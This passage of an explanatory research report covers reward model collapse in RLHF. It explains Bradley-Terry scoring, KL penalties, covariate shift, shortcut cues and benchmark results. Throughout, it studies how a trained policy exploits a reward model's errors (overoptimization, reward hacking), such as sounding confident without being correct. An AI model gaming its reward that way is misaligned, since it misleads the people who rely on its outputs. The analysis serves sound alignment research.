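# Reward model collapse on out-of-distribution inputs in RLHF

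## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to collapse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward behaviour that people prefer but can't write down as a formula. People compare answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains on those scores instead of direct human judgments. Researchers first developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarizing text, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to make GPT-3 follow general instructions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses RLHF, applying it to reasoning models before training them on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

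RLHF uses a reward model because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. The reward model learns from a limited set of prompts and answers, and its scores can be badly wrong on inputs unlike those. Training pushes the language model toward answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Some researchers call this breakdown "reward collapse" or "reward model collapse". Others use the same terms for quite different things, and telling the meanings apart takes some knowledge of how the RLHF pipeline works.

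### From demonstrations to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, or good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the reference policy is the fixed starting point for measuring how far the policy has drifted.

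Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers and a label for the better one, so ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a model already trained on demonstrations, removed the final layer, which produces words, and had it output a single number. They kept this model at 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

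The last step needs prompts but no human labels. The policy answers one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable. In iterated RLHF, researchers then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy further. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations, and a smaller part came from models also trained with PPO.

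### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison contains a winner and no number. To get from winners to scores, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by pairwise contests. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common type. For a prompt x and answers A and B, with r for the reward model's score, the formula is

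P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would choose A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2.0 gives about 88 in 100, and a difference of zero gives even odds. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

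Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the answer that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the other, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the labeler chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31, and the next training step narrows the gap between the two scores. The loss sums only over pairs that somebody compared. It does not constrain the scores for other prompts and answers, which depend on how the network extrapolates.

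The natural test of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score on preference pairs kept out of training. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on the labelers whose judgments they had trained on. Those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so on familiar material the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's judgment would have.

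### Optimizing against the score

If the policy simply maximized the score, it could wander anywhere. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for leaving the neighbourhood of the reference policy. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, training maximizes the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (natural-log units) of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets the price. Take an answer that the policy is now 20 times as likely to write as the reference policy was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the answer must score 0.3 points higher to be worth the move. (InstructGPT's full objective has one more term, which keeps the model in practice at predicting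 ordinary text, because RLHF had cost it some performance on public benchmarks.)

Ouyang and colleagues say they use the penalty to limit overoptimization, the stage of training at which the score still rises while true quality falls. The standard recipe therefore already includes a safeguard against a reward model that can't be trusted everywhere. But the penalty depends only on how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, so it applies at the same rate whether the reward model is right or wrong.

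Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but without changing the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one is the output. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the original policy is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n is convenient for experiments because researchers can optimize harder against a reward model just by drawing more samples.

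Checking whether optimization has gone too far requires knowing the true quality of the answers, which would take fresh human judgments at every stage of every run. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against the smaller models and recorded both the proxy reward, which is the small model's score, and the gold score, which stands in for human judgment.

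Much of what we know about reward model failure comes from set-ups of this kind, which have three limits. The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it presumably becomes unreliable on inputs far from them. Its labels are also more consistent than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score always wins, whereas the InstructGPT labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of their comparisons. Finally, the gold and proxy models all belong to the GPT-3 family, so the simulation will not reveal errors they share.

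### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input. The input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if either is of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) built separate tests for prompt shift and answer shift. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of labelers judged both sets, so the shift was in the material rather than the labelers' preferences.

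In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then had two versions of LLaMA3-8B write new answers to its validation prompts. One version was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was then trained on preferences as well. GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair, following the original dataset's protocol. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine and colleagues, 2023) also treats unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately and finds that accuracy falls under distribution shift.

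A preference dataset covers a minuscule share of the possible prompts and answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines two fractions to describe this. Context coverage is the share of all possible prompts on which anyone gave feedback, and output coverage is the share of all possible answers to those prompts that received feedback. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^45 possible answers of just ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no policy would write, so this count overstates the problem. Still, no labeling budget could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and a reward model in use is always extrapolating to some degree.

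The two shifts also have different causes. Prompt shift depends on what people ask. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and questions about code were very rare in it, so a programming question in French is far outside that distribution. Developers can limit this shift by choosing their prompts, which matters because *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts outside the reward model's distribution often make RLHF unstable. Response shift comes from training itself, so it occurs even when every prompt is ordinary. Training changes the answers that the policy writes, and the InstructGPT reward model had learned mostly from answers written before that change began.

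### One word, several failures

Song and colleagues (2023) give the most carefully worked-out use of the term "reward collapse" in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*. They found that late in training on rankings, a reward model gives every prompt the same distribution of scores, a problem unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. This is a defect because different prompts should have different score distributions. A request for a short story about one's best friend allows many gradations of quality, so the scores of its answers should run smoothly from low to high. A question about the capital of New Zealand has one right answer, so the scores should cluster at the top and the bottom.

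The cause is the loss function. Suppose a network is large enough to fit every ranking in its training data, and its scores range from 0 to 1. For each prompt, training settles on the scores that minimize the sum of −log σ(difference) over all pairs of answers. Apart from the scores, this sum depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the content of the prompt has no effect on it.

When a prompt has three ranked answers, the best gets a score of 1 and the worst gets 0, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. If the middle answer has score m, the part of the loss that depends on it is −log σ(1 − m) − log σ(m), which is smallest at m = 0.5. Every prompt with three ranked answers therefore ends up with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. That may be reasonable for the story. But if a labeler ranks answers about the capital with Wellington first, Auckland second and Sydney third, Auckland scores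 0.5 even though it is plainly wrong.

To remedy this, Song and colleagues make the function inside the sum depend on the prompt. A function that penalizes small gaps steeply spreads the answers' rewards out evenly, which suits the story. A linear function pushes the rewards of the better half of the answers to 1 and those of the worse half to 0, which suits the question of fact. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-Neo-1.3B with 128 prompts and DeBERTa with 8,192 questions, and report that the prompt-aware functions significantly alleviated the collapse. A person or a classifier still has to decide how open-ended each prompt is.

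This collapse occurs on the prompts the reward model was trained on, so it is not an OOD failure. The model can rank the answers perfectly throughout and still space their scores wrongly, which matters because policy training maximizes scores, not ranks. The collapse also takes a long time to set in, so it was probably mild in the reward models that Lin and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data.

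The use of "reward model collapse" closest to the OOD problem comes from Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, who propose a corrector, a separate model that rewrites another model's answers into better ones. In arguing that a corrector could help iterated RLHF, they use "reward collapse" and "reward model collapse" within a few lines of each other, apparently for one problem, in which the preference data no longer match the answers the policy writes and the error builds up from round to round. This is response shift, although they call the preference dataset OOD relative to the policy, where most authors would call the policy's answers OOD relative to the dataset.

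However, Ji and colleagues never define the term or measure collapse. Their multi-round experiment tracks how helpful and safe the resulting language models are. They don't report any reward model's accuracy before or after the supposed collapse, so the experiment doesn't show whether one took place or how bad it was.

For support they cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey that discusses another kind of collapse. In what the survey calls "mode collapse", the policy's answers lose their diversity because reinforcement learning favours giving high-scoring answers with high probability, which could happen even with a flawless reward model.

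Other papers use the term even more loosely. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara et al., 2024), which deals with models that generate images and proteins, uses "reward collapse" to cover lost diversity, drift from the training data and exploitation of an imperfect reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term for training runs that fail quickly when many training samples share a long common opening. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed when the model's reasoning shrinks below a set length, such as 500 tokens on a mathematics benchmark, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. This criterion identifies a failing policy and doesn't compare a reward model's judgments with anyone's preferences.

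### The definition used here

Reward model collapse has no standard definition. In this report, it means a severe loss of agreement, on out-of-distribution inputs, between a reward model's rankings and the preferences it is meant to represent. Those preferences may come from human labelers or, in a simulation, from a gold reward model. The definition uses rankings because reward scores have no fixed zero. A reward model can collapse in this sense whether or not a policy has exploited the failure yet.

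Any exact threshold for a "severe" drop in accuracy would be arbitrary. Random guessing gets 50% of preference pairs right, and the InstructGPT reward models got 72.4% right for labelers whose judgments were used in training, so only about 22 percentage points separated a working reward model from a useless one. When Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on labelers whose judgments were not used in training, accuracy fell to 69.6%, which nobody would call a collapse. A fall to 55% surely would be one, and below 50% the reward model scores the worse answer higher more often than not.

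The definition deliberately excludes a large class of errors that are already present in the labels. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on those labels might well give a high score to a helpful answer to a dangerous request. The final evaluation would count this as a mistake, but the reward model has reproduced its labels correctly and would make the same mistake even on familiar prompts from the dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues point to a related flaw that also occurs in-distribution. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which averages over annotators who disagree and may not match any actual person's preferences.

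The two kinds of error can look the same. Suppose a policy starts giving confident, false answers and the reward model scores them highly. The labelers may have rewarded confidence even when the answer was wrong, in which case the fault is in the labels. Or, as in an example from Casper and colleagues, confident answers in the original data may also have tended to be correct. The reward model then learned to reward confidence, which was a good guide until the policy learned to sound confident without being right. Showing the new answers to the original labelers can distinguish the two cases. If the labelers also rate them highly, collecting more of their labels will only reinforce the error. If they rate them poorly, the reward model has failed on unfamiliar answers, and the new ratings are the data it lacked.

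## Why does a reward model lose accuracy away from its training data?

A reward model can extrapolate wrongly even when it has plenty of comparisons and the labels are correct. One reason is that a model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will match them where it has data. Another is that if a kind of answer makes up only one in a hundred training examples, errors on it barely affect the training loss, but they matter a great deal once the policy writes that kind of answer half the time.

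### A good fit in the wrong place

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Response shift is an example, because the labelers' preferences stay constant and only the answers change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that covariate shift can make a reward model inaccurate no matter how many comparisons it was trained on. Their argument assumes the reward model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences exactly.

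Suppose that labelers care only about length and prefer answers of 200 words, so that an answer of L words is worth −((L − 200)/100)² to them. The reward model can only multiply the length by a constant, r = aL, so it cannot represent this preference. The reference policy writes between 50 and 150 words. In that range the longer answer is always better, so training makes a positive, and the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Once its answers run from 250 to 400 words, the shorter answer is always better, and the same reward model ranks every pair wrongly. Ranking these answers correctly requires a negative a, but more comparisons of short answers would only make the estimate of the positive a more precise.

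The general argument has the same shape. Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest average loss on the reference policy's answers, and θ* those with the lowest average loss on the current policy's answers. Unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers lead to θ°. But the policy now needs scores for its own answers, and there

loss at θ° ≥ loss at θ*.

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only while the policy matches the reference policy, which is usually just for the first update. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that after that, the reward model generally pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and that RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

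The inequality follows from the definition of a minimum, so it doesn't show that the gap is ever more than zero. A gap can come from misspecification, and in the length example it disappears if the reward model has a second parameter, r = aL + bL², which lets it represent the labelers' preferences exactly. Unlimited comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words then determine the whole curve, including its peak at 200 words, a length no training answer reached. θ° and θ* are the same, and the shift does no harm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this. For a large set of well-specified problems, maximum likelihood on the old data, which is how reward models are trained, predicts the new inputs about as well as any method could.

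A well-specified reward model can also fail away from its training data, though more data from the same distribution would eventually correct it. Its excess loss on new inputs shrinks roughly as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples, the matrix I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much predictions on the new inputs depend on those parameters. In the length example, b has little effect on pairs between 50 and 150 words but a large effect at 400 words. A model fitted to a modest number of noisy comparisons might therefore put the peak at 160 words or at 300.

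Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the reward model can represent, though they don't try to establish this for real reward models. They illustrate the consequences with a simulation that has a single prompt. Each "answer" is a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to copy that surface. Its accuracy on pairs drawn from the current policy starts high and drops quickly as the policy moves, while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Retraining the same network on the same comparisons, with more weight on those the current policy would be likely to produce (importance weighting), restores much of the accuracy near the current policy. This works because the old data still contained useful information about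 that region, but the four units had been fitted to a different one.

A reward model with billions of parameters can approximate an enormous range of functions, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found no systematic studies of misspecification in models that large. Simulations with a gold reward model don't settle whether such models are misspecified, because the simulated labels introduce some misspecification themselves. In the language experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred. No finite difference in scores gives a Bradley-Terry probability of exactly 1, so no reward model can fit these labels perfectly, although it could still rank every pair correctly.

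### Preferences that don't fit one score per answer

Making the network larger removes only some kinds of misspecification. A reward model gives each answer a single number, and some patterns of preference can't be represented that way, however large the network is.

Suppose one labeler ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, but a randomly chosen labeler prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. No set of three scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

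In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) show that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model of such preferences matches each training answer's average win rate against the others, weighted by how common those others are. It doesn't necessarily match the result for each pair. If A, B and C are equally common, each wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score.

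If B makes up 80% of the answers and A and C 10% each, A scores well because most of its comparisons are with B, and C scores badly for the same reason. The fitted scores are about 0.48 for A, 0 for B and −0.48 for C, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C about 72% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If A makes up the 80% instead, with the same labelers and answers, C gets the highest score and the model correctly ranks it above A.

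*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that whenever a Bradley-Terry model can't capture the preferences exactly, there is another distribution over the same answers for which the best-fitting reward model has different gaps between its scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the scores be any function, so neither more labels of the same kind nor a bigger network removes this dependence on the distribution. Policy training can therefore change which reward model fits best without producing any new answers, because it changes how common the existing ones are.

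Munos and colleagues propose using a pairwise preference model instead, which takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. An ideal model of this type outputs the true probability for each pair, which does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data. They expect real preference models to depend much less on the source of their data than reward models do, but add that approximate models and finite data bring some of the dependence back. They don't measure the difference. Their experiments compare finished policies on a summarization task, and they warn against using the results to judge which approach is better. The theorem therefore identifies a real cause of lost accuracy without showing how large the effect is. The effect should be small if people's preferences are nearly consistent with a single score.

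### How a rare error becomes a common one

Whatever their origin, a reward model's errors matter in proportion to how often the policy triggers them. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the damage. They put all rewards between 0 and 1 and define the error on a prompt and answer as the learned reward minus the true one. Let w be the frequency of a prompt and answer under the policy, divided by its frequency in the reward model's training data. The average error under the policy equals the average of w times the error over the training data, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

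|average error under the policy| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training data),

where C = √(1 + χ²).

The chi-square divergence χ² measures how far the policy's inputs have moved from the training data, and 1 + χ² is the average of w² over that data. C is 1 when the policy's inputs have the same distribution as the training data, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces inputs that were rare in training.

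Suppose the reward model overscores 1% of the training answers by 0.8 and scores the rest exactly. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.8²) = 0.08. If the policy shifts to drawing half its answers from the overscored group, the average overscore is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, fifty times the 0.008 on the training data. In the bound, w is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for the overscored answers and 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for the others. The average of w² is about 25.25, so C is √25.25 ≈ 5.03 and the bound is C × 0.08 ≈ 0.402, slightly above the true value of 0.4.

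In the same example, ordinary testing can miss the problem. If both answers in a pair are overscored by 0.8, their order doesn't change, so only pairs with exactly one overscored answer can be misranked as a result. These make up just under 2% of pairs when the answers are like those in the training data, so accuracy can fall by at most two points. InstructGPT's reward models lost more than that when the labelers changed. On the policy's answers, half of all pairs contain exactly one overscored answer, so accuracy could collapse by as much as 50 points even though the reward model had excellent test results.

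The bound was nearly exact here because the policy moved straight toward the reward model's errors, but it can also be far too pessimistic. If the policy instead drew half its answers from a different 1% of the training data, where the reward model's scores are exact, C would still be 5.03 and the bound still 0.402, but the average overscore would be only about 0.004. Like the KL penalty, C measures how far the policy has moved but not how accurate the reward model is on the answers the policy now favors.

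C is also at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. The prompt factor is the square root of the average, over the labeled prompts, of the squared ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in the labeled data. The response factor is calculated the same way from the frequencies of answers under the policy and the reference policy, for the prompt on which the two differ most. In the analysis of Tang and colleagues, the reference policy also supplies the answers for labeling. If questions about code make up 2% of the labeled prompts and 20% of those in use, the prompt factor is about 1.63. With a response factor of 5.03, C could then be as high as about 8.2, and a root-mean-square error of 0.08 could become an average error of 0.65. During training only the response factor changes, starting from 1.

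The bound is more useful for explaining how errors grow than for certifying a particular reward model, for two reasons. First, C can be very large. It is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats between the policy's inputs and the training data, so at 10 nats it is at least 148. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 would then give a bound above 1, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues have to assume that C is finite. Second, nobody can compute the training error directly, because it compares the learned reward with the true reward, and the data show only which response won each comparison.

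### Why the policy moves toward the errors

Policy training doesn't wander into the overscored answers by accident. With the usual KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the objective has an exact formula:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Raising an answer's score by d therefore multiplies its weight by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, an extra 0.4 multiplies it by about 55.

In the earlier example, suppose the overscored 1% of answers are truly worth 0.1 but the reward model gives them 0.9, while it correctly gives all other answers 0.5. The formula then gives these results.

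| β | Share of answers overscored | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Average overscore | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.087 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A moderate change in β takes the policy from almost unharmed to almost entirely wrong, while the proxy reward rises with each row. When half the policy's answers are overscored, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 1.6 nats, less than that of best-of-16 sampling. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy is safe if the reward model's errors are large and concentrated.

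According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning the policy earns much less true reward than the best available policy. In the table, the training error is 0.08 throughout, but at β = 0.05 the policy earns a true reward of only 0.11, while the reference policy earns 0.50.

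The table takes the reward model's errors as given. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a case where a neural network must first learn the reward. The inputs are random vectors, and the true reward depends only on a vector's position along one hidden direction (a single-index model). A two-layer network learns the direction and then the shape of the reward along it. The researchers measure success by the resulting policy's true reward, because a policy can do badly even when the average error on reference inputs is small. The exponential in the formula can magnify mild errors wherever the reward is large.

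A smaller β brings the policy closer to one that concentrates on the best inputs, but it also increases the effect of learning errors. Higuchi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss for a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, when training examples are weighted by their observed rewards. The part of the bound due to the network's limited size and its error in estimating the hidden direction grows as β^(−1.75). Halving β multiplies that part by about 3.4, before counting a coverage factor, similar in role to C, that can also grow. The bound is even larger if the weights come from an imperfect learned reward instead. Actual losses may grow more slowly than these upper bounds. The network also learns from noisy numerical rewards, which are more informative than the comparisons used in RLHF.

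### Cues that stop working

One likely reason a reward model overscores a particular group of answers is that it relies on shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the common ones.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the problem formally by dividing the features of a prompt and answer into those that reflect real quality and those that are spurious, such as length, tone or agreement with the user. Ideally, the reward depends only on the first group. But if the preferred answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding agreement. It then ranks far fewer pairs correctly on new data where quality varies as before but the preferred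 answers no longer agree with the user. In the earlier example, the overscored answers would be those with the cue but without the quality.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that more data from the same distribution would not help. The result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model but fits an implicit reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Training can give weight to the spurious cue in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of the cue on average, or differences in the cue may correlate with differences in quality, which makes the cue partly predictive of preference. Both are properties of the distribution, so a larger sample doesn't change them.

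With unlimited data, a reward model will keep relying on a cue that merely correlates with quality only if something is misspecified. Suppose that labelers' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on quality alone, and that the reward model can detect quality from the text. Unlimited data will then drive the weight on the cue to zero, as long as its correlation with quality isn't perfect, because quality already predicts the choice probabilities exactly. The cue can keep its weight if the reward model can't detect the quality in question. For example, the model may be unable to determine whether a historical claim is true, which leaves a confident tone as the best available guide. The cue also keeps its weight if the labelers themselves respond to it, but then the fault is in the labels, which the reward model has learned correctly.

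Limited data alone can lead a reward model to learn shortcuts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that a limited set of preferences can't separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 99% of pairs. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, only 300 distinguish quality from length, and if labelers disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, many of those 300 will be mislabeled. A reward model that relied on length alone would get 99% of the pairs right before counting labeling noise, and the 300 pairs that could correct it would make up only 1% of the terms in the loss.

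Some of these cues appear very early in an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the answers in preference datasets and trained reward models, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on what was left. Training on full answers from one dataset of about 80,000 pairs gave 75.85% accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Training on only the first 40% of each answer gave 76.35%, and the first quarter still gave 69.92%. With another training dataset, keeping only the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%.

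In these datasets, the opening of an answer is usually enough to predict the label, so training does little to make a reward model assess the ending. The experiment doesn't show that such a model fails. The early signal carried over to RewardBench, and it is sometimes legitimate. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, which one answer gets right and the other gets wrong in the first sentence. The risk is that a policy learns to open well and continue badly. Testing for that would require pairs in which the flaw comes late, since accuracy on ordinary benchmark pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on these.

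Surface cues that mark better answers in one dataset can also mark worse answers in another. *UNMASK* (2026) searches automatically for simple features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, the strongest predictors mostly concern length and formatting, and they mark the rejected answers. A reward model that had learned to favour long, heavily formatted answers would do badly there. In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals predict the label with perfect precision. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The search examined only the data, not any reward models, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones models use.

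Evidence from reward models themselves is harder to interpret. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that several standard reward models give markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematics problems, the reverse of the familiar bias toward long answers. But the comparison averages scores across many problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Bradley-Terry training also constrains only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a lower average score on one group of problems needn't mean that the model would prefer a shorter solution to any of them.

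A better test changes only the cue. Moya and colleagues build such pairs, which they call ties, by altering a surface feature of a preferred answer while keeping its quality approximately the same. Any gap between the two scores then measures how much the reward depends on that feature. These edits are hard to make without also changing quality. For example, padding an answer to twice its length without adding content makes it worse, so a reward model that gives it a lower score may be correct.

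## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar prompts and answers?

Researchers measure the loss directly by freezing a reward model and changing only its inputs. Their results range from no loss to accuracy far below chance. How strange an input looks to a person is a poor predictor of how badly the model will do on it.

### Shifting prompts and answers separately

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model trained on English comparisons of summaries by translating the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages across the three languages. Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's confidence (its Bradley-Terry probability) and its accuracy.

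| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, over three times as much as translating the prompts. Machine translation can make two summaries harder to tell apart, which may explain part of that drop.

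The same researchers then damaged the English text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. Light damage to the answers reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on clean text, though the researchers point out that the original labels may no longer have applied. If this pattern holds for real answers, the riskiest are the slightly unfamiliar ones, which a drifting policy writes first.

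Completely random prompts hurt accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, but this could be because the reward model barely uses the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this weakness with 1,097 items, each containing four answers in different styles and a set of prompts that make each answer the right one in turn. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers the same way, so it would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% and 49%, respectively. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so the benchmark may not reflect what real users would choose.

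### From one preference dataset to another

Lin and colleagues also tried a more realistic shift than translated summaries. They trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on five others. Across three base models and three training sets, accuracy averaged 76.6% on held-out pairs from the training dataset and 66.3% on the other datasets.

Some datasets are simply harder than others, so it is more informative to keep the test set fixed and vary the training data. These are the results for reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model:

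| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' votes, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena. On HH-RLHF, the Arena model was only 54.2% accurate, which is low enough to call a collapse. But GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while people labeled the other two datasets, and HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences in what the labelers preferred, rather than from a failure to judge unfamiliar text.

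*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong reward models trained on labels from weaker ones. It also measures the strong model's gain over the weaker one separately on the training domain and an unseen domain, because a method can increase the gain on one domain but not the other.

### Small edits, large losses

The standard test set for reward models is *RewardBench* (2024), whose preference pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then tested ten of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard. The table gives the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

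| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Keyboard typos | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
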